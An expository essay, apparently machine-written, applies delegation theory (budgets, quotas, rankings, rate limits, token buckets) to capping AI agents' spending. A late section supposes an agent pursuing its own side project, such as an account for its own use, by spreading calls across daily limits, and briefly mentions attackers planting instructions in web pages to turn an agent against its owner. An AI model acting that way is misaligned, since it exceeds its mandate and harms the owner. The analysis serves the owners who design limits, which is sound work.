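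*Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) extends capping an agent against its bias from one decision to many. If the bias is constant and the owner knows it, the cap is a ceiling on the weighted average of the actions. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* reports that Frankel proves such a ceiling is exactly optimal for quadratic payoffs when the states are independent draws from the same normal distribution. For other distributions, he shows that it comes close to optimal as the number of independent decisions grows.

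Every job misses by the smaller of b and d, so the owner can set the ceiling by the one-job rule, with the average worth of the jobs as the state. The best ceiling per job equals the average worth of the jobs in the batches where the ceiling binds. With a bias of $200, this is $800 for a single job but almost exactly $500 per job for a hundred jobs, or $50,000 altogether. The average worth of a hundred jobs is rarely more than $60 from $500, so an agent that wants $200 extra on each will practically always hit the ceiling. With a bias of only $20, the best ceiling for the hundred jobs is about $52,900 in total.

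All of this assumes the agent knows the limit and plans for it. An agent that learns of the cap only when the gateway refuses a call has no reason to economise earlier. With a bias of $200, it would spend $700 on an average job and use up $50,000 after about 71 jobs, leaving the other 29 with nothing. The typical miss would be about $350, worse than the $289 from a fixed order.

TokenOps deals with part of this problem. When a run has spent about 80 per cent of its budget, the system switches it to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. An agent that knew its budget from the start could do better, because most of the money is already spent when the switch happens.

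### What a shorter window costs

Suppose the agent has twelve jobs, three a week for four weeks, and each is again equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $1,000. If the agent sees all twelve in advance and must spend $6,000 over the month, the surplus share is 11/12, or 92%. If it must spend $1,500 each week, the share is 2/3, the same as with three jobs. If it must spend exactly $500 on each job, the share is zero. Expected spending is $6,000 in all three cases.

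The weekly rule loses value because the agent cannot move money from a light week to a heavy one. If one week's jobs are worth a total of $600 and the next week's $2,400, the agent overspends by $300 on each job in the first week and underspends by $300 on each in the second. More weeks don't help, because a window that holds n jobs gives a share of (n − 1)/n however many windows there are.

| Jobs per window (12 in total) | All jobs in the window seen first | Jobs seen one at a time |
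|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 39% |
| 6 | 83% | 59% |
| 12 | 92% | 74% |

Some of the fall from 92% to 67% comes from a difference in foresight, because an agent with a monthly budget may not know next week's jobs either. If it sees three jobs at the start of each week but has one budget for the whole month, the formula for surprises used earlier gives 119/144, or 83%. The weekly reset by itself therefore lowers the figure by about 16 percentage points.

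An owner may accept that drawback for the sake of speed. An agent with $6,000 for the month can spend it all on the first day, while a weekly limit of $1,500 gives the owner time to notice a problem when $4,500 is still unspent. A short window suits an owner better than a long one if they worry more about undetected faults than about money going to the wrong jobs.

A rolling window avoids the sudden reset but does not solve the allocation problem, because unspent money still lapses. After three weeks without a purchase, an agent with a rolling weekly limit of $1,500 can spend only $1,500.

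Nested limits, such as the per-cycle, per-task and per-day limits in AWS's guidance, raise the same issue. If the caps on single tasks add up to less than the daily cap, the daily cap never binds and the agent cannot shift money between tasks. Looser caps do less harm. With a hundred jobs and a total of exactly $50,000, adding a cap of $800 on each job still raises the typical miss from $29 to a little over $60, because the agent can no longer give the largest jobs what they are worth. In return, the owner is protected against a single very large purchase.

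If the bias is constant and the same for every job, caps on separate categories such as models or providers are only a hindrance once a budget has fixed the total. They can help with other kinds of bias. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World*, studies a person who knows he will later be tempted to save too little. He may want to cap his spending on particular goods, sometimes in addition to a minimum-savings rule, which limits his total spending. The result holds only if he later learns how much he wants each good relative to the others. The caps don't help if there is only one good, or if he learns only how much he values the present relative to the future.

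### One action in n periods

A rate limit often limits the number of actions but not their size. Suppose the cloud agent may put one job on a dedicated cluster every four days. One job arrives each day, and the owner's gain from giving it the cluster is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. If the agent has to use the cluster exactly once in the four days, this is a quota of one "use" and three "don't use" actions.

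The agent should use the cluster today if today's gain is higher than what it can expect by waiting. Let V₁ be the expected gain from waiting when one day is still to come. On that last day it has to take whatever job arrives, so V₁ = 1/2 in thousands of dollars. With more days to come, it will again choose the better of using the cluster and waiting. For a uniform θ this gives

Vₖ₊₁ = E[max(θ, Vₖ)] = (1 + Vₖ²)/2

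so V₂ = 5/8 and V₃ = 89/128. On the first of the four days, with three still to come, the agent should use the cluster only for a gain above 89/128, or about $695. The threshold then falls to $625 and to $500, and on the last day any job will do. The expected gain over the four days is about $742. It would be $500 if the owner fixed the day in advance, and $800 if the agent could see all four jobs at the start.

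The thresholds of $500, $625 and $695 are also the largest amounts on Frankel's sequential lists for one, two and three jobs. In both problems, each figure is the average worth of the job that gets the most sought-after item.

Agents share these thresholds if their own gain from acting has the form p + qθ, with q positive. The number p might stand for a love of clusters or a dislike of the paperwork. Since the agent must act exactly once, it gets p on whichever day it acts, so p drops out of the comparison, and q only changes the scale. Frankel's quadratic-loss agents belong to this group. Their payoff is −(c(a) − θ)², and if c₁ and c₀ are the values of c for acting and not acting, the gain from acting is

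2(c₁ − c₀)θ − (c₁² − c₀²)

which is a straight line in θ and slopes upward whenever c₁ is larger than c₀. Agents that combine the owner's payoff with a private cost of acting share the thresholds too.

An agent whose gain rises with θ² waits for better jobs than the owner would, because it puts more weight on the chance of a very good job later. It accepts only jobs worth at least $577 when one day remains after the current one, and at least $679 when two remain. On the third day, it would pass over a $550 job even though the owner would rather use the cluster.

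Rate limits in use allow at most one use, so p matters again. If p is zero or positive, the agent always uses the cluster by the last day, and the thresholds stay the same. If acting costs the agent the equivalent of $300, it leaves the cluster unused on the last day unless the job is worth more than $300 to the owner. On the day before, it waits unless the job is worth more than $545. As with spending, a ceiling has the same effect as the exact rule for agents that like to act, but it lets reluctant agents do too little.

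### When there is no last period

Many agents run indefinitely, so there is no last day on which to check the total against the quota. Later decisions may also matter less. *Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) adapts the quota by fixing the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action. If each day's delay multiplies an action's weight by δ < 1, an action t days from now uses δᵗ times as much of the quota as the same action today.

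The unused allowance earns interest. If the agent starts the day with an allowance of q and acts, it has (q − 1)/δ the next day. If it waits, it has q/δ. With δ = 0.9, an allowance of one action grows to slightly more than two after a week of waiting. An agent that uses its whole allowance at once can never act again. One that waits until its allowance reaches 10, the discounted number of actions from acting every day for ever, must then act every day. Frankel fixes the expected number because allowances can fall between whole numbers. An agent with 0.4 of an action left can act with a probability of 40 per cent.

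Frankel finds that menus of discounted quotas are optimal in a repeated relationship between a principal and an agent. In his doctoral thesis, *Contracting over actions* (Frankel, 2011), they remain optimal even if the principal can make any payments over time. That result assumes that the agent cares only about which actions it takes, regardless of the state. An agent that prefers to order a cluster whether the job is large or small fits this assumption.

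An ordinary weekly rate limit instead restores the full allowance every week, however much the agent used before, and cancels anything left over. The agent therefore gains nothing by saving its allowance beyond the end of the week, so on a Friday it may give the cluster to a mediocre job rather than let the allowance expire.

### How tightly a limit holds

A common design for rate limits, the token bucket, does let an agent save some of its allowance. The tokens here are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model. The bucket holds at most B permits and gains r of them per unit of time until it is full. Each action uses up one permit, and the system refuses an action when none is left. Over any stretch of time t, the agent starts with at most B permits and gains at most rt more, so it can take at most

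B + rt

actions. With a bucket of 10 and one new permit a minute, that is 70 actions in an hour and 1,450 in a day.

Over a long period, the refill rate r sets the total number of actions allowed, and the bucket size B determines how much the agent can shift from quiet times to busy ones. With r = 0, the bucket is a cumulative action budget of B. With a small B and a steady refill, the agent must spread its actions evenly, so it can make little use of what it knows about the jobs.

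A fixed window can let through twice its limit in a short time. An agent with a cap of $100 a day can spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. A rolling window prevents this by limiting spending to $100 in any 24 hours. A vault that the owner refills to $500 every Monday has the same weakness as the fixed window, because the agent can empty it just before the refill and again just after. Fireblocks recommends combining scheduled refills with an hourly or daily cap, which limits how quickly the agent can empty the vault.

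The timing of the charge also matters. Cloudflare checks the limit before each call but records the cost only after the call finishes, and it warns that a burst of simultaneous calls can briefly exceed the limit. When the gateway lets the last call through, recorded spending is still below the limit, and the only unrecorded costs are those of the calls then in progress, including the last one. The final total therefore exceeds the limit by less than the combined cost of those calls. For an agent that makes one call at a time, the overshoot is less than the cost of one call. For an agent with 200 calls of 50 cents each in progress, it can reach almost $100, which would nearly double the spending allowed by a $100 limit.

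To rule out overshoot, a system has to reserve the highest possible cost of a call before sending it and release the unused part afterwards. These reservations can block calls that the budget would probably cover. If $10 is left and a call could cost up to $3 but usually costs 30 cents, only three calls can run at once, although thirty would probably fit. Microsoft's TokenOps checks the next call's highest possible cost against the money left and can then shorten the permitted answer or halt the run.

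Such a check needs an up-to-date count. In an early test of TokenOps, two agents in separate processes worked on one run with a $2 cap. Each process kept its own count, so together they could have spent $4 while passing every check. Microsoft moved the count into one shared record. Reading that record before every call adds a delay, so by default TokenOps checks a local copy and updates the shared record just after the call. Simultaneous calls can therefore still exceed the cap. An owner who needs a strict limit can have TokenOps read the shared record before every call, despite the delay.

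## How much must the principal know to set the limit?

A budget of $50,000 for a hundred jobs works well if the owner knows that a job is worth $500 on average. Frankel's guarantee covers every constant bias the agent might have, but it assumes the owner knows the distribution of states. Someone who has just deployed an AI agent may know as little about its workload as about its preferences.

### What a wrong total costs

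An agent that sees all N jobs first and must spend exactly K misses on every job by the gap between K/N and the batch's average worth, whatever its constant bias. If θ̄ is the batch average and m is its expected value, the expected loss per job is

E[(K/N − θ̄)²] = Var(θ̄) + (K/N − m)²

The first term arises because some batches happen to contain more valuable jobs than others. The second comes from the owner's forecast and disappears when K equals Nm. She therefore needs to know only the average job to set the best total, as long as limits on single purchases don't bind. She needs to know more to set a quota or a ranking, because every amount on the list depends on the shape of the distribution.

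In the table, jobs are independent and equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $1,000, but the owner overestimates their average and sets an exact total to match. An underestimate of the same size costs at least as much, because the agent can't spend less than $0 on a job.

| Owner's estimate of the average job | Typical miss, 100 jobs | Surplus share, 10 jobs | Surplus share, 100 jobs | Surplus share, 1,000 jobs |
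|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (correct) | $29 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| $550 | $58 | 87% | 96% | 97% |
| $600 | $104 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| $700 | $202 | 42% | 51% | 52% |
| $800 | $301 | −18% | −9% | −8% |

Having more jobs reduces the effect of luck but not the error in the forecast. With a hundred jobs, an error of $29 in the estimated average, or about 6 per cent, is enough to double the expected loss.

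A negative share means that the owner would have done better to order $500 for every job. But an owner who believes that jobs average $800 would have ordered $800 for each, with a much larger loss. For any total K, the loss under the exact budget is smaller than the loss from ordering K/N for every job, and the difference is always the variance of a single job minus the variance of the batch average. A bad forecast therefore adds the same loss under both rules, and the agent's knowledge reduces the loss by as much as before.

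An owner who is unsure of the workload and expects only a mild upward bias should err on the side of a high spending cap. If the cap on a hundred jobs is $10,000 too high, an unbiased agent leaves the extra money unspent, and an agent with a bias of $20 overspends by about $20 a job. If the cap is $10,000 too low, even the unbiased agent falls about $100 short on every job. This advice fails for an extreme spender, which always spends up to the cap.

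### When every job becomes expensive on the same day

If each job has variance σ² and every pair of jobs has correlation ρ, the variance of the batch average is

Var(θ̄) = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

With the right total, the surplus share is then

(1 − ρ)(N − 1)/N

which approaches 1 − ρ as N grows. Moving money between jobs is no help when they all need more at once. If the owner knows about the correlation, the exact budget is still max-min optimal, but it is worth less.

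Suppose the cloud agent handles a hundred jobs a day. On an ordinary day, each job is worth between $200 and $600. Each day has a one-in-five chance of a surge in visitors to the firm's website, and during a surge each job is worth between $700 and $1,100. The average job across all days is worth $500, so the owner sets an exact daily budget of $50,000. On every job, the agent overspends by about $100 on ordinary days and underspends by about $400 during a surge. The correlation between two jobs on the same day is 0.75, and the surplus share is only 25%, however many jobs the agent handles in a day.

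A longer budget period helps if surges on different days are unrelated. With one exact budget of $1.5 million for thirty days, and an agent that sees each day's jobs in the morning, the share rises to 90%. Resetting the budget daily lowers the share far more here than it would if the jobs were independent. But a month-long budget would not help with a price rise that lasts all month.

The owner could also tie the budget to something she can observe. If she can tell ordinary days from surge days by visitor numbers, she can allow $40,000 on ordinary days and $90,000 on surge days, and the share goes above 99%. The signal has to be one the agent cannot produce itself.

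Correlation can also be negative. If visitors move between two regions while their total stays the same, the servers in one region need more computing exactly when the servers in the other need less. The total worth of the two jobs never changes, so a budget equal to that total gives the owner her best possible outcome.

States that persist over time also complicate the more elaborate rules. Ball and Kattwinkel cite Guo and Hörner (2018), who study an agent whose need for a good tends to continue from one period to the next. The best rule in that case is not a discounted quota. Other rules for persistent states use statistical tests to reject unlikely sequences of reports, but these tests depend on the principal knowing the underlying process precisely.

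An owner who is unsure of the average cost of a job faces much the same problem as one whose jobs are correlated. To her, an expensive first job suggests that the rest will be expensive too. She has to set the total in advance, and adding more jobs to the batch doesn't remove that uncertainty from it.

### Quotas with few decisions or a wrong forecast

A quota can lead to both kinds of error. Ball and Kattwinkel illustrate this with a manager who allocates computing power among an employee's projects. The employee would like it for every project, but some projects need it more. Suppose there are a hundred projects and the quota is thirty allocations. If forty projects have a high need, the employee gives all thirty allocations to those projects, and the other ten high-need projects get none. If only twenty have a high need, ten allocations go to projects that should not have received one.

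With more than two kinds of decision, one surplus case can displace others. Suppose a quota requires 34 small, 33 medium and 33 large purchases, but the jobs turn out to be 33 small, 33 medium and 34 large, so one large job cannot get a large purchase. If the purchase amounts are evenly spaced and the loss is the square of the error, the agent gives that job a medium purchase and gives one medium job a small purchase, because two small errors produce a smaller total loss than one large error. Two jobs then get the wrong amount, although the forecast was off by only one. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies" because in their model the agent reports what each case is like and the quota restricts the reports.

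Their error bound, which no other rule without payments can improve on, limits how long such cascades can get. For any batch, the bound depends on the distance between the quota and the actual mix of cases. Averaging over possible batches gives a bound on the expected error. This bound falls as the number of decisions grows and rises with the number of kinds of case. If a quota governs which of three medications a doctor prescribes to each of 200 patients, the expected share of patients who get the wrong one is at most 10%.

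A wrong estimate of the distribution adds an error that remains even over many decisions, but the error is modest when the estimate is nearly right. In the same example, if the quota for one medication is one percentage point below the need, fewer than 2% of a large group of patients get the wrong medication.

The results assume that the agent knows every case before it decides, that the number of kinds of case is finite, and that the agent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate decisions of the same type. The principal's intended decisions must also satisfy cyclical monotonicity. This means the agent never gains from rotating the intended decisions among any group of different cases, so that each case gets the decision intended for the next and the last gets the one intended for the first. The condition holds for an agent with increasing differences whenever the principal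 wants better jobs to get larger amounts, so it covers the agents for which Frankel designed his rankings.

The expected-error bound also requires the cases to be independent. With a single agent, the bound for a given batch does not require independence, so it still holds on the day of a surge, but it is weak that day because the actual mix of jobs is so far from the quota.

### When the owner knows the agent but not the workload

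In *Prior-Free Delegation*, the principal knows the agent's preferences and the range of possible states, but not how likely each state is. She judges a rule by its worst expected payoff over all distributions, which is the same as judging it by the state in which it does worst. The rule may also involve chance, so that the agent reports a state and receives a lottery over actions.

For an agent that wants to spend too much, the optimal rule divides jobs into up to three regions:

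- For the smallest jobs, the agent spends what it likes, provided the disagreement there is small enough. The paper calls this accommodation.
- For jobs in the middle, each reported value leads to its own lottery. Higher reports bring a higher average amount but also more risk.
- For the largest jobs, every report leads to the same lottery.

The risk in the middle region discourages exaggeration. An agent with a small job could receive more on average by claiming a larger one, but with squared losses it dislikes uncertainty about the amount. The owner also dislikes the risk, so she uses only as much as she needs to keep the agent honest.

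When the bias is constant, the first region is empty. For jobs worth up to $1,000 and a bias of $500, the rule's formula gives a worthless job $408 with certainty. Every job worth at least $500 gets a lottery with an average of $750 and a standard deviation of $322. The typical miss is never more than $408, compared with $500 for an agent that spends as it likes. With a bias of $200, the guarantee improves only from $200 to $198, and few owners would let a lottery set their spending for a $2 improvement.

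If the agent's lowest ideal action is at or above the principal's highest, the best rule is one fixed action halfway between the principal's lowest and highest ideal actions. In the cloud example, this happens when the bias is $1,000 or more, and the owner orders $500 for every job. If the bias is exactly $1,000, the agent wants to spend $1,000 on a worthless job, which is what the owner wants to spend on the best possible job. An agent with a worthless job then ranks every lottery the same way the owner does for the best job, so any option she would prefer for the best job would also attract that agent.

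*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines that analysis of a single decision with a second group's independent work on the same problem. It first considers rules that do not involve chance. If the bias is at most $500, the owner can do no better than let the agent spend anything up to $1,000, the most that any job could be worth. If the bias is larger, she should order the agent to spend $500. When the bias is $200, the $800 ceiling from the one-job example does not improve the guarantee. The agent still overspends by the full $200 on a job worth $500, and the ceiling causes a $200 shortfall on a job worth $1,000. The case for the lower ceiling depended on knowing how common each size of job is.

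The principal can reduce the worst typical miss by choosing the permitted amounts at random. In the paper's example, for a bias of $500, the rule permits only $250 with a probability of one third, and otherwise anything from $500 to $1,000. The two sets do badly on different jobs, so mixing them lowers the worst typical miss from $500 to $433. The best random rule lowers it to $408, the same as with the lotteries. That rule always offers a default of $408, never permits anything between $408 and $592, and sometimes adds a range of larger amounts whose limits vary at random.

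The gap is meant to stop the agent from asking for a little extra on every small job. An owner could implement this rule as an approval step. She would announce the smallest amount available above the default, the agent would choose whether to apply, and a random draw would decide whether it could choose a larger amount. He and his colleagues also show that she doesn't need to know the exact bias. If she knows only that it is upward and no greater than some maximum, the rule designed for that maximum is still optimal, even if the bias changes from job to job.

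### Why linking decisions then gains nothing

When the principal in *Prior-Free Delegation* has several jobs, she also does not know how the jobs' values are related. Her best guarantee then comes from applying the best one-job rule to each job separately.

The proof assumes that the jobs in a batch are perfectly correlated, so they are always worth the same amount, and that this amount follows the worst distribution for a single job. The agent then gains nothing by trading one job off against another. Any rule for the whole batch gives the same average payoff as some rule for a single job, so it can't beat applying the best one-job rule to each job separately. These separate rules keep their guarantee under every other pattern of correlation, because each one works whatever its own job is worth.

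An exact budget can do much worse in this setting than a separate rule for each job. Suppose the owner knows that the agent's bias is $200 and sets a budget of $50,000 for a hundred jobs. If every job is worth $1,000, the agent spends $500 too little on each. With a cap of $1,000 per job instead, its spending would never have been off by more than $200.

The result applies to quadratic losses and payoffs that add up across jobs, and it requires the disagreement to have essentially the same form in every job. When the owner's ideal spending on each job equals what the job is worth, constant biases may point in opposite directions on different jobs but must be the same size. If an agent overspends by $200 on backups and $400 on forecasts, the proof no longer applies, and linking the jobs might help. An owner who knows that her jobs have little to do with one another can also rule out the extreme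 case of perfect correlation, which gives her a reason to pool them.

### Is the bias or the workload harder to predict?

In any given batch, an exact budget is better than free spending if the owner's error in forecasting the batch average is smaller than the agent's bias. Suppose the owner knows only that the average will lie between $300 and $700. A budget of $500 per job misses the average by at most $200, however large the agent's constant bias is. If she can't rule out a bias of more than $200, she should pool the jobs under that budget. If she is confident that the bias is at most $50, she gets a better guarantee by letting the agent decide each purchase separately, with each job capped at the most it could be worth.

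Uncertainty about preferences thus favours a pooled budget, while uncertainty about the workload favours separate limits, and the owner of a newly deployed agent may face both. If jobs may be worth anything from $0 to $1,000, she can't guarantee a typical miss of less than $500 against an extreme spender, because that agent reaches the same total whether the jobs are all worth nothing or all worth $1,000. She can achieve this poor guarantee with either an exact budget of $500 per job or a fixed order of $500 for each job.

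But the budget is at least as good as the fixed order in every batch, because the agent can still split the total equally and departs from that only where the owner would. Even with no usage history and no limit on the agent's bias, she therefore loses nothing by replacing fixed orders with an exact total. A ceiling doesn't guarantee this, because a thrifty agent can leave some of it unspent.

The agent's own spending is a poor basis for improving the owner's forecast, because it reflects the agent's bias as well as what the jobs are worth. Suppose she lets the agent spend freely on a hundred trial jobs worth $500 each on average. If its bias is $200 per job, the bill comes to about $70,000. If she makes that the budget for the next hundred jobs, the agent will go on overspending by about $200 on each. An agent that benefits from a larger budget would also have a reason to spend more during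 the trial.

A better approach is to have someone else judge what a sample of jobs was worth. If she bases the total on the average of M such jobs, and all jobs are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected surplus share for the next N jobs is

1 − 1/N − 1/M

For a hundred jobs, a sample of ten gives 89% and a sample of 25 gives 95%. If the workload is stable, a principal with no usage history can therefore make up for it fairly easily with a small sample.

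The sample has to cover the conditions the agent will face. In the surge example, 25 jobs from a single ordinary day would suggest an average of about $400. A daily budget of $40,000 based on that estimate would be about right on ordinary days but would leave the agent roughly $500 short on every job during a surge, and the surplus share would be only about 6%. The owner needs to sample jobs from many days, including some with a surge, because more jobs from the same day would not help.

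## For which objectives does the guarantee hold, and what if the agent is hostile?

The owner can estimate what her workload is worth from a sample of jobs, but she can learn little from it about how the agent will use the budget she sets. Frankel's guarantees depend on assumptions about the agent's preferences. A two-job case is small enough to test those assumptions one at a time.

The values of the two jobs are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent sees both values before it spends, and it can spend between $0 and $1,000 on each job. The expected loss per job under three rules, in the same squared units as before, is as follows.

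- The owner orders $500 for each job. The loss is the variance of one job's value, 1/12.
- The owner sets an exact budget of $1,000. An agent with any constant bias misses on both jobs by the gap between $500 and their average value. The variance of that average is 1/24.
- The owner asks for a ranking and assigns $333 and $667. An honest ranking leaves only the variance around those amounts, which is 1/18.

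These losses match Frankel's formulas for two decisions. The other figures for this example are direct calculations from the same assumptions, not results from his paper. The typical miss is $289 under the fixed order, $204 under the budget and $236 under the ranking.

### Agents that misuse a budget

Suppose the agent prefers to spend the same moderate amount on every job. With $1,000 for two jobs, it spends $500 on each. The loss is 1/12, so the owner gains nothing from the agent's knowledge.

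An agent that prefers extremes spends $1,000 on one job and nothing on the other. If it gives the money to the better job, the expected loss on that job is the average of (1 − larger value)², which is 1/6. By symmetry, the expected loss on the other job is also 1/6, so the loss on each job is twice what it would be under a fixed order. If the agent doesn't care which job gets the money and picks one at random, the expected loss on each job rises to 1/3.

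A ranking works against both the moderate agent and the extreme one, provided that they have increasing differences. The loss stays at 1/18.

The budget can tolerate some departure from a constant bias. Let m again be the strength of the agent's response to a job's value, with m = 1 matching the owner's. For m between 0 and 1, the loss under the budget is

(1 + (1 − m)²)/24

For larger m, the limits of $0 and $1,000 begin to bind, and the loss rises towards 1/6. The budget does better than the ranking when m is between about 0.42 and 1.74, and worse than the fixed order only when m is above about 2.9. An owner who thinks the agent responds to differences roughly as she does can therefore use a budget without knowing m exactly.

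### Which results need a single peak

For a budget to work, the agent's payoff must equal the owner's payoff plus a constant multiple of total spending. Single-peaked preferences, with one favourite amount for each job, are neither sufficient nor necessary. They are not sufficient because the moderate agent and the extreme agent can both have them. They are not necessary because an agent that differs from the owner only in how much it likes spending would still divide a fixed total as she would, even if she wanted each job to run on a full dedicated cluster or not at all.

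| Rule | What the agent's preferences must satisfy | Single peak needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one decision | A known upward bias with quadratic loss | Yes |
| Fixed-sum budget | The owner's payoff plus a multiple of total spending | No |
| Fixed mean and variance | Quadratic loss and a linear bias with positive m | Yes, by assumption |
| Ranking, all jobs seen first | Increasing differences | No |
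| Sequential quota | Loss of the form (c(a) − θ)², where c never decreases | Yes, apart from ties |
| Quota, with either timing | The owner's payoff plus any private cost of actions | No |

Frankel shows that the ranking is max-min optimal even if the only possible agents are those with increasing differences and convex preferences, which favour the ends of the range over the middle.

Software often makes all-or-nothing choices. A coding agent, for example, may run the full set of tests on a change or none. The guarantee holds if the agent's owner can collect the changes, have the agent rank them, and fix how many get the full tests. If the agent has to decide on each change as it arrives, she needs a stronger assumption. The sequential quota's guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose objective has two peaks, unless that objective differs from hers only in a private cost, such as a dislike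 of slow tests.

### When actions are worth something only in combination

Frankel assumes that payoffs add up across decisions, but in much of the work people give to AI agents, they don't. Moving a database to a new server might take 40 calls to outside programs. An agent that stops after 39 leaves the firm with nothing, or with a half-moved database.

This kind of dependence does not by itself undermine a budget. If the agent's payoff is the owner's payoff from the whole set of jobs plus a multiple of total spending, the two still agree on everything else once the owner fixes the total. A ranking is more fragile because the argument for honest ranking relies on swapping the amounts for two jobs and comparing the payoffs from those two alone. If the swap also affects the payoff from a third job, an agent with increasing differences may gain from a false ranking.

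A bigger problem arises when the agent has an aim of its own that is valuable to it only if completed. Suppose a side project, such as setting up an account for the agent's own use, takes 12 calls. A cap below 12 blocks the project, but lowering the cap from 100 calls to 50 may change nothing, because both leave room for all of it. If the agent instead has a constant bias, lowering a binding cap by a dollar reduces spending by a dollar.

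A tighter cap can still discourage a side project if the agent also cares about the owner's jobs. Suppose there are a hundred jobs that each take one call, with values drawn independently and uniformly between $0 and $1,000. A side project of ten calls displaces the ten least valuable jobs the agent would otherwise have done. Those ten jobs are worth about $5,500 in total under a cap of 50 calls and about $8,500 under a cap of 20. An agent that values the project at $7,000 would go ahead with it under the looser cap and drop it under the tighter one, while an agent that values it at $10,000 would go ahead under both.

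An owner who needs the 40-call database move cannot rule out a harmful 12-call plan by capping calls. A cap can separate harmful plans from useful ones only if the harmful ones need more of the metered quantity. A daily limit does not change this if progress carries over from one day to the next, since an agent limited to five calls a day can finish the 12-call plan in three days.

### An agent that wants the opposite

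An opposed agent has a payoff equal to the negative of the owner's, so it gains whatever she loses. An attacker might create one by planting instructions in a web page that an agent reads. Under the ranking, this agent gives $667 to the less valuable job and $333 to the more valuable one, and the loss per job is 1/6. Under the exact budget, it spends $1,000 on the less valuable job and nothing on the more valuable one. The loss per job is then 1/2, six times the loss from a fixed order.

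If the agent might be opposed to the owner, no rule guarantees the owner more than the fixed order does. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any rule, including one with menus, lotteries or questions about the agent's preferences. Choose any message the rule allows, and imagine an agent that sends it whatever the jobs are worth. If jobs arrive one at a time, choose a fixed plan of messages.
2. The rule responds to the jobs only through the agent's messages. A fixed message therefore leads to actions, or to odds over actions, that have nothing to do with what the jobs are worth. The owner cannot do better with them than with the best actions she could choose without information, so her loss is at least 1/12 per job.
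3. The opposed agent could send the same message. If it sends a different one, it does so because the owner then loses at least as much. Her loss against this agent is therefore at least 1/12 too.
4. Ordering $500 for each job limits her loss to 1/12 against every agent, so no rule has a better worst case.

Apart from the figure of 1/12, the argument does not depend on quadratic losses, additive payoffs or single peaks. With quadratic losses, any discretion makes the guarantee strictly worse. A rule that leaves the agent a real choice must allow some outcome other than $500 for each job, and the agent can choose that outcome every time without looking at the jobs.

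The second step fails if the owner can check something about the jobs without relying on the agent, such as whether the website is slow. Her guarantee then rises from the value of the best uninformed action to the value of the best action given what she can verify.

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* contains a similar result for a receiver who relies on a sender for evidence, which the sender can select but not falsify. If the sender's preferences may depend on the state in any way, the best rule is still a quota, which the receiver should set as if she expected only the least informative evidence the sender might provide.

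Even slight hostility can do this damage. Frankel's agents with private costs place either a positive weight or no weight on the owner's payoff. Suppose instead that an agent loves spending and very slightly prefers the owner to do badly. If it can spend freely, its love of spending leads it to put $1,000 on every job, for a loss of 1/3. An exact budget of $1,000 for the two jobs removes the spending motive and leaves only the slight ill will, so the agent acts as if fully opposed and the loss rises to 1/2. The same effect makes an agent with only weak concern for the owner behave like a perfect agent under the budget.

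The table gives the loss per job for each agent. The last column shows the losses when the exact budget of $1,000 is combined with a floor of $333 and a ceiling of $667 on each job.

| Agent | Fixed order | Exact budget | Ranking | Budget with limits on each job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Prefers moderate amounts | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| Prefers extremes, better job first | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
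| Opposed | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The limits on each job cut the damage from an opposed agent by two thirds, and they reduce the budget's advantage only slightly when the agent's bias is constant. The limited budget does better than the ranking if the bias is constant, does worse if the agent prefers moderate amounts, and does equally well in the other two cases.

### How much hostility can a rule tolerate?

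Suppose the agent is opposed with probability ε and otherwise has a constant bias. The budget beats the fixed order on average if

(1 − ε)/24 + ε/2 < 1/12

which holds when ε is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The ranking beats the fixed order if

(1 − ε)/18 + ε/6 < 1/12

which holds when ε is below 1/4. Comparing the left-hand sides shows that the budget beats the ranking only when ε is below 1/25. The budget with limits on each job beats the fixed order up to about 29 per cent, and it beats the plain budget once ε is above about 2.4 per cent.

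For any number of jobs with uniform values, the owner loses three times as much from a reversed ranking as she gains from an honest one, so the ranking's break-even probability stays at 1/4. The budget's break-even probability rises from 1/11 to about 1/7 as the number of jobs grows.

More jobs weaken the case for a budget over a ranking. With a hundred jobs, an honest ranking captures 98% of the possible surplus, compared with 99% for the budget. An opposed agent causes a loss per job of about 0.58 under the budget and 0.33 under the ranking. The budget's extra flexibility is therefore worth having only if the chance of an opposed agent is below about 0.3%.

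An owner who can estimate ε can also change the amounts on the list. If the two amounts are 1/2 − x and 1/2 + x, the loss is 1/12 + x² − x/3 with an honest ranking and 1/12 + x² + x/3 with a reversed one. The best choice is

x = (1 − 2ε)/6

When ε is 10 per cent, the amounts are $367 and $633. When it is 30 per cent, they are $433 and $567, and the ranking still beats the fixed order. The threshold of 1/4 therefore applies only if the owner keeps the amounts at $333 and $667. If she brings them closer together as her suspicion grows, she gains from the ranking as long as the probability that the agent is opposed is below 50 per cent.

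### Do AI agents have stable preferences?

All these calculations assume that the agent ranks the options and acts on that ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and pooled the answers to get the probability of a model preferring one outcome to the other in each pair they compared.

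They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that a language model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Larger language models fitted this description better. The researchers also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples contained a cycle. Choices made by tossing a coin would produce cycles in 25% of them.

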